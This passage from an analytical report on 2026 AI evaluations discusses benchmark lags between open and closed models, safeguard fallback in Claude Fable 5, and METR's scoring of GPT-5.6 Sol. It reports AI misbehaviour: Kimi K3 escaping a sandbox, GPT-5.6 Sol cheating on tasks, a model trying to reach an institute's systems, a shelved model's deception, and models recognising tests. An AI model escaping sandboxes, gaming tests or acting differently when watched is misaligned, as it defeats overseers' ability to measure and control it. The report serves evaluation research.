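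The six-month lag for GLM-5.2 isn't strictly comparable with the eight-month lag for V4, because by July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests V4 did worst on, and added ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Some of the apparent progress may come from those changes.

### The preliminary test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which explains that they could run only a selection of security tests because of how K3 was hosted.

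On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the benchmark's most serious outcome, while the leading models reached it on 20 tasks on average. The institutes also used a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path and no active defenders. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

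K3's overall security rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Results on that benchmark also varied between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report, a difference of about two standard errors.

K3 may also need closer supervision during tests than other models. A researcher reported in August that it had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). A model that gets online during a benchmark could look up the answers.

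### Reasons for doubt about CAISI's results

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks or marking suit some models. CAISI has promised a detailed description. It also says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This protects against picking V4's worst scores afterwards, but a set fixed in advance can still favour one kind of model. A dated public list would let readers confirm the commitment.

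CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud APIs, so only American companies could have seen the test questions and trained later models on them. There is no evidence that any did. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also used versions of the leading American models with their filters disabled, which ordinary customers could not get.

CAISI's cost comparison depends heavily on the choice of reference model. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.5. On security tasks that both models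 always solved, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's comparison helps a buyer looking for the cheapest model at V4's level, but it doesn't show how much less V4 costs than expensive models.

CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, so it has a stake in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" in CAISI's press release for an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025. The 2026 reports are more restrained and include results that favour the Chinese models, such as V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models. The near parity on six of V4's nine benchmarks also comes from CAISI's own data.

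Political control over publication is harder to dismiss. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume.

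The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out anyway. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the published version appeared at least a month after the model. It also covers less than some earlier reports. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) positions about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in August that CAISI no longer publishes such results. If officials can decide which results appear, readers can't tell whether the published evaluations are typical of all those CAISI has run.

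Money also limits the work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost six times that.

### Other estimates of the lag

Several other sources estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. UK AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on its simulated networks. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it takes a series of scores, usually 5 points apart, and records when a closed model first passed each score and how many months later an open model did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a separate security index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*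 (scaling01, 2026) both use the Artificial Analysis index, and the latter also calculates a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3.

| Estimate by | Model | Tests | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short security tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
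| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Security index | 6 to 7 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Best open models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Best open models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

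Estimates of a single model's lag vary with the tests used. Kimi K3's lag is about three times as long on one index as on the other, although the same person calculated both. In the LessWrong post, the lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice that on public ones, which supports the idea that keeping tests secret affects the result. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 matches the private figure, and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is close to the public one.

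The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers with secret questions often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, and faults at those hosts may have lowered the open models' scores. Some closed models may also have benefited from earlier exposure to the ARC-AGI puzzles. CAISI avoids faults at outside hosts by using its own servers, but this does not correct for earlier exposure to the puzzles.

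An eight-month gap is also not unusual. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These figures measure the age of the closed models that an open model has now matched, and don't predict when open models will match today's best closed models.

### What downloaded weights permit

Downloaded weights don't change, so anyone who disputes CAISI's score for V4 on a public benchmark can run the same questions on the same weights years later. To repeat the test exactly, they would also need the same software, number format and random settings, and preferably the same hardware, since hardware affected scores in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

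The tester can also study the model's internal activity, and UK AISI has a team that does safety research of this kind.

Testers who suspect that a downloaded model failed a task because it didn't understand the format can also train it on a few examples and test it again. CAISI ran both models as released, and UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

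Few testers can use these freedoms on the largest models. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At 8 bits each, the parameters alone would fill 1.6 terabytes of memory.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the filters that a developer can place around an API, and can remove its training to refuse requests. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the released version through prompts.

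## Claude Fable 5: measuring a model behind its safeguards

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without filters, but most testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, could not. Fable 5 runs on the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but filters stop Fable 5 from answering many questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when a weaker model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as wrong.

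### What a tester received instead of an answer

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Fable 5's answers). The biology and chemistry classifier was so broad that it caught most requests on those subjects. Another classifier covers work on building leading AI models.

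According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a request is flagged in the Claude apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the customer by default gets a refusal that includes the category of the reason. If the customer has turned on fallback, another model answers instead, and the response shows this.

Claude Code switches to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Code records the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Two testers who left every setting at its default could get different scores for the same model, because one would collect refusals and the other answers from Opus 4.8.

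For the first two days, Anthropic weakened some answers on AI development without telling the user. Testers could not count these answers because they had no way to distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original system card quoted by Willison (2026), but a tiny share of ordinary traffic can be a large share of a benchmark about AI research. *Behold Mythos!* describes sharp criticism from developers and researchers. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure with visible blocking and fallback.

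### The evaluators' choices

| Evaluator | Treatment of flagged requests | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answers | One blended score, 64.9 on the Intelligence Index |
| Vals AI | Opus 4.8 answers; in a second set of scores, each refusal is a failure | 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks | Opus 4.8 takes over; separate results for tasks Fable 5 did alone | 22.0% overall, 22.8% alone |
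| ARC Prize | No test on its private puzzles at launch | None at launch |

Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's own figure was less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and a single flagged one is enough to make it count. If each request has a probability f of being flagged, a session of k requests contains at least one flagged request with probability

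1 − (1 − f)^k

For sessions of 20 requests, a 5% rate corresponds to an f of 0.26%, or about one request in 400. On Humanity's Last Exam, where each task is a single question, the fallback rate was 9%, about 35 times as high. The calculation exaggerates the contrast, since flagged requests probably cluster in the same sessions. The benchmark rate is probably higher because benchmarks contain much more advanced science than ordinary conversations do. The difference in units can't explain it.

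Counting refusals as failures instead of using fallback lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the model's rank on GPQA Diamond from second to 94th. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

A customer who switched on fallback would get correct answers to about 93% of GPQA questions, and one who kept the API's default would get correct answers to about 56%. Neither score measures what the underlying model can do.

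### Bounds on the unseen capability

Suppose the model itself answers a share a of all questions correctly, and the filters block a share r. At worst, the unfiltered model would fail every blocked question. At best, it would solve them all:

a ≤ unfiltered score ≤ a + r

The width of this range is r, and asking more questions of the same kind does not narrow it.

Vals AI's scores give an a of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond. If both scores come from the same runs, they also limit r, the share of questions the filters blocked. The scores differ by 37.6% of all questions, which Opus 4.8 must have answered correctly after the filters blocked them. One model or the other answered another 6.8% incorrectly, so r is between 37.6% and 44.4%. The unfiltered model could score as low as 55.6%, and its highest possible score is between 93.2% and 100%, depending on r.

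Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5, averaged over five runs. This is within the range, but a much lower score would be too. The blended 93.18% is close to Anthropic's figure because Opus 4.8 also does very well on these questions. CAISI measured about 91% for Opus 4.8, and having a model that scores 3 points lower answer 40% of the questions lowers the blended score by only about 1 point.

The replacement can matter more on harder tests. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a blended score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam but did not report how many of the fallback answers were correct. If they were all correct and Fable 5 would have failed those questions, its unfiltered score would be 53 − 9 = 44%. If they were all wrong and Fable 5 would have answered correctly, it would be 62%. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 without tools is 59.0%.

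A tester can narrow the range by assuming that Fable 5 is ahead of Opus 4.8 by the same margin on blocked questions as on the rest. The blended score was about 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, so

lead on answered questions = 7 / (1 − 0.09) = 7.7 points

loss from fallback = 0.09 × 7.7 = 0.7 points

This probably underestimates the loss. Anthropic built the filters for subjects where it considers the new model much more capable than Opus 4.8, so the new model's lead on blocked questions may well be larger.

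Anthropic could test both versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with fallback to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs. If the whole loss of 3.7 points occurred in those runs, they scored about 18 points lower than they would have without the filters. That drop is much larger than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own. The flagged tasks may be ones where Mythos 5 has an unusually large lead, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when continuing another model's work. Run-to-run noise could also explain much of the loss, since the standard error is up to 2.3 points on the overall difference, or 11 points on the flagged runs.

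The cybersecurity filters block the central task in ProgramBench, rebuilding a program from its compiled file, so Anthropic published no score for Fable 5. A tester who switched fallback on would have measured Opus 4.8 instead. Counting refusals as failures would have given a score close to zero, and the bounds would run from zero to 100%.

### Scores on answered questions only

A tester who leaves out the refusals is scoring the model on a different test, because the filters select questions by subject and the remaining ones include far less biology and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered is a / (1 − r), which is between 89% and 100% for the possible values of r.

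Dropping refused questions from a model's score can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 60 physics and 40 chemistry questions. Without its filters, model A would solve 57 physics and 32 chemistry questions, or 89% overall, but the filters block all the chemistry. Model B has no filters and solves 54 physics and 38 chemistry questions, or 92%. If the tester drops A's refusals, A scores 95% and appears to beat B. Scoring both models on only the physics questions is a fair comparison, with A at 95% and B at 90%, but it doesn't measure their ability in chemistry.

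Agents' Last Exam compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8%. On the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and had an overall pass rate of 22.0%. These figures do not fit together if all tasks count equally:

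0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0

Opus 4.8 would have to take over in only about 15% of tasks to produce the 22.0%. The 35% may count tasks with a refusal in any of several attempts, or the overall rate may weight the tasks differently, but the article does not define either figure. The share of tasks that Fable 5 failed to complete alone is therefore uncertain.

GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks, slightly above its pass rate on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone, so the flagged tasks were no harder for it. The drop to 17.6% is therefore more likely due to the switch to Opus 4.8 than to the difficulty of the flagged tasks, although chance may also have contributed.

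### Data retention and private test sets

Testers who wanted to keep their questions secret faced another obstacle, because Anthropic required every prompt to Fable 5 and every answer to be stored for 30 days. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that it changed nothing for ordinary consumers, whose data the company already kept.

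Anthropic says it retains data from requests because some misuse, such as an espionage or extortion campaign, becomes visible only across many of them. The company promised not to train models on the data. Its staff can't read the data by default, and Anthropic logs each exception. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to retain no data, so that its semi-private puzzles stay secret. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the new rule but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also withheld private prompts.

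Testers have to trust the developer under either arrangement, since they can't check whether it has deleted their questions. But retention creates a copy that could leak or be used for another purpose. The risk is greatest for private tests of biology and cybersecurity, because their questions are the most likely to be flagged, reviewed by a person and stored for longer.

ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. It dates the entry 9 June, the day of the release, but does not state when or on what terms it ran the tests. The list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so The Decoder's figure of roughly 20% for the Fable models must come from elsewhere.

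Companies in regulated industries also objected to the retention rule, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer normally does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. For eligible evaluators, zero retention removes the main objection to using a private test set.

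### Anthropic's reasons and the evaluators' complaints

Anthropic knew that the filters would block legitimate work. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called them "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A drug developer and someone building a weapon can use the same knowledge, and a malicious user can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also considers an answer from Opus 4.8 much better for users than a refusal.

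The evaluators complained that they could not fully measure the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that removing the filters would not solve the problem, because the score would then describe a version the public can't use, while a score measured with the filters on can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. This is a good reason not to present an unfiltered score as the performance of the public product, but someone assessing how dangerous the weights would be if stolen needs the unfiltered score.

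Anthropic's reasons for filtering also concern the general public, and they don't require withholding unfiltered versions from vetted testers. Before the release, Anthropic arranged for some outside evaluators to access versions with fewer safeguards, but most organisations that publish benchmark rankings had to work with the public version.

### Withdrawal and changing filters

Evaluators had only three days with Fable 5 before a US government order on 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw it. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the report revealed no dangerous ability unique to the model, because less capable models could produce the same results.

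*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A tester who ran half of a coding benchmark in June and the rest in July would have combined results from two different systems, even though the API still used the same model name.

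| Date in 2026 | What changed for users of Fable 5 | Which model took over |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Broad filters; hidden weakening of answers on AI development | Opus 4.8, except on AI development |
| 11 June | Visible blocking and fallback on AI development | Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | Withdrawal | None |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity filter | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer fallbacks on biology | Opus 5 for biology |

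The August change could raise a blended score because Fable 5 answered more questions itself and the newer Opus 5 took over on the remaining biology questions. If Artificial Analysis reran Fable 5 after 7 August, the new filters as well as the new AI judge may have raised its September score on Humanity's Last Exam.

Readers can interpret a Fable 5 score only if the tester publishes the run date and the fallback model along with the usual settings.

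### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, again with a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model's cybersecurity filters intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code than Fable 5's did. Users may now ask Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for professional life sciences research still go to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

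The filters continued to affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

Anthropic's launch table also mixes scoring rules. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on a task whenever its safeguards intervened. When Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened, an Opus model completed the task. The reported rise from 17.1% to 31.4% therefore combines an improvement in the model with a more lenient scoring rule. Anthropic does not report how often the safeguards intervened, so readers can't separate the two effects. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, both models scored zero on tasks where their safeguards intervened.

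Artificial Analysis again published a blended score for Fable 5.1, but it reported fallback as about 4% of output tokens instead of a share of tasks. This can't be compared with the earlier 8% of tasks, because a short science question uses far fewer tokens than a long agent task. The 4% of tokens could come from more or less than 8% of tasks.

By November, ARC Prize was able to publish results for Fable 5.2 on all three of its benchmarks, including 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Access to private tests had improved, but evaluators had no common rule for scoring refusals. They could keep their different rules and still make their results comparable by publishing three shares of the total: questions blocked (r), questions the main model answered correctly (a), and blocked questions the fallback model answered correctly (c). Readers could then calculate every version of the score:

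refusals counted as failures = a

blended score = a + c

answered questions only = a / (1 − r)

bounds on the unfiltered model = a to a + r

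## GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos: access before release and beyond the public API

Evaluators who tested Fable 5 through the public API could only put bounds on its unfiltered capabilities. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without filters, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR still could not settle on a score, because its estimate of the length of task the model could handle was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the tasks on which the model had cheated. Some other models from 2026 were never released to the public, and outsiders know them only from a few arranged tests or from their developers' accounts.

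### What OpenAI supplied

For its evaluation, METR received several things that ordinary customers do not get:

- a "railfree" version of the model, without filters, in addition to the final version
- the model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI normally hides
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex
- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier report on risks

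OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post before publication. The informal understanding was that they would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR reports that it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

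Readers can't check what happened during the review, but OpenAI evidently did not remove every unflattering finding. The published post reports, for example, a higher rate of detected cheating than METR had seen in any public model in the same harness.

### What a time horizon measures

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so METR has people with relevant expertise do the tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

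p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours completes 79% of three-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks.

A horizon of 11 hours describes success on METR's own collection of mostly software tasks. It does not mean that the model works for 11 hours or can replace a person for that long. The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. If a model passes nearly all of them, the curve never falls to 50% within the range METR has tested, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation.

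### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
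| Success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the task collection to measure reliably |

A smaller example shows how the scoring rules give different results. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails the other three. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The automatic grader records seven passes. A tester who sees only those passes can't work out the other two scores or notice that there is a problem.

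Someone has to read what the model did, and customers of the public API can do part of this because a tester who runs the harness can log every command. Without the model's raw reasoning, though, it is harder to tell whether the model knew it was breaking the rules or found a fault by accident.

METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits a claim about the work a model will deliver, since a faked solution is useless to the person who asked for it. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out the tasks where a model cheated can bias the result, because the model may cheat mostly where it is stuck, and the remaining tasks would then be too easy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also gave METR no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit was 11,400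 hours. Counting cheating as success rewards skill at finding faults in a test, which is a different ability from solving the tasks.

Even the lowest estimate assumes that METR caught every attempt to cheat. The UK's AISI refined its own cheating monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had identified, but still treats its counts as lower bounds. In one of AISI's security tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, which triggered a security alert but did no damage.

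METR believes that the prompt and the wording of a task also influence how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different horizons for the same model. Counting cheating as success raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, whereas it had only roughly doubled the first estimate for GPT-5.4.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. Although METR had unusually good access for an outside tester, it based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

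### Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of users since early April 2026. CAISI nevertheless tested it and published the scores in an appendix to its July report on GLM-5.2. The table gives the scores for five of the nine benchmarks, in per cent with standard errors.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
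| ExploitBench (security) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (software) | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on only two of the nine tests. Its 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench was more than ten times the standard error of the difference, and its lead on SWE-bench Verified was nearly four times the standard error. Chance could explain the gaps on the other seven, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on four of those. Some of the seven are too easy to separate the two models, but the results don't support the idea that a model must be better at everything because its developer restricts access to it.

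CAISI used versions of all three models without system-level filters, but these versions still had the refusals their developers had trained into them. If Mythos Preview declined some of the security tasks, its scores on those tasks understate what it can do.

These results were of limited value to the public because they appeared about three months after Anthropic had given the model to its first users, and more than a month after the release of Fable 5, the model's successor for general use.

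Mythos 5 had no independent evaluations at launch, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Fable 5 shares its weights, so outsiders' scores for Fable 5 are a fair guide to Mythos 5 wherever Fable 5's filters did not intervene. In biology and security, readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own figures.

### A shelved model and two mathematical results

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Customers could not test the model's behaviour or capability. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is a later model, so its scores can't stand in for GPT-6.1's.

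If companies shelve models that fail their safety tests, a trend measured on public models reflects which models they chose to release as well as what they could build.

Outsiders could check the mathematical work of OpenAI's internal models without access to the models. On 26 October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Six papers dated 4 December present an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with a Lean proof of the main result.

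A checked proof establishes that the system solved the problem, with no room for doubt about contamination, grading or a favourable harness. But calculating a success rate also requires knowing the failures, and OpenAI's readers can't count the problems that the same models failed to solve. They also can't measure how much computing each proof took or find out whether customers could get the same result from a released model.

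### What a release lag hides

The public trend gives a rough idea of how far an unreleased model might be ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 3.6 months. If the best unreleased model is t months ahead of the best public one, its horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

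For a two-month delay this is 2^0.56, or about 1.5, and for a four-month delay it is 2^1.11, or about 2.2. Both delays have precedents. About two months passed between the restricted launch of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, and nearly four passed between OpenAI's announcement of o3's scores and its release of a model by that name.

In November, the longest time horizon METR found for a public model was about 27 hours. If public models lag unreleased ones by two months, the best unreleased model would have had a horizon of about 40 hours. If the lag is four months, it would have been about 58 hours.

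The calculation assumes that the trend is steady, that models inside the companies follow it too, and that the developer had the finished model t months before release. The last assumption may be wrong in either direction, because a company can keep improving a model until the day of release, or release a cheaper and weaker version, as OpenAI did with o3. The calculation can't be applied to a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no release date.

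The trend covers only tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models' judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 2.2-fold lead on software tasks may correspond to a much smaller lead, or none, on tasks that require judgement.

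The doubling time seems fairly secure. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for this reason. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon lengthens in the same proportion, so the ratio between two models' horizons doesn't change. With a 10% margin on the doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.0- to 2.4-fold difference in horizon.

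No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy tasks, and this bias could change the doubling time.

Both lags hide less than the choice of rule for cheating does. On the same trend, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest and middle estimates corresponds to

3.6 × log2(71 / 11.3) = 9.5 months

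of progress. An outsider who wants to know how capable a new model is may therefore gain more from the logs of a released model than from a score for an unreleased one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The calculated lag would be too low if progress inside a company had become faster than the public trend. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for such an acceleration, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

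The public trend already includes recent models and uses a different measure, so halving the 3.6 months for this reason would be wrong. But if horizons inside a company doubled every two months, public measurements that lagged by four months would understate them by a factor of 4.

Readers can see little of the evidence because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

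The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different estimate, but outsiders can't attempt one without the redacted evidence.

The arrangement allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

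### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of access before release is that a model may notice it is being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in normal use, or could hold back if the test measures capability. The 96% comes from tests of behaviour and shows only how often the thought of being tested occurred, so it is not evidence that any capability score was too low. It does mean testers need to read the reasoning as well as the answers. The UK institute warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, so the reasoning may become a poorer guide.

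Apollo Research considers this one of three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An evaluator who receives only a finished model through an API can't examine the company's internal use or its procedures.

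### The case for secrecy

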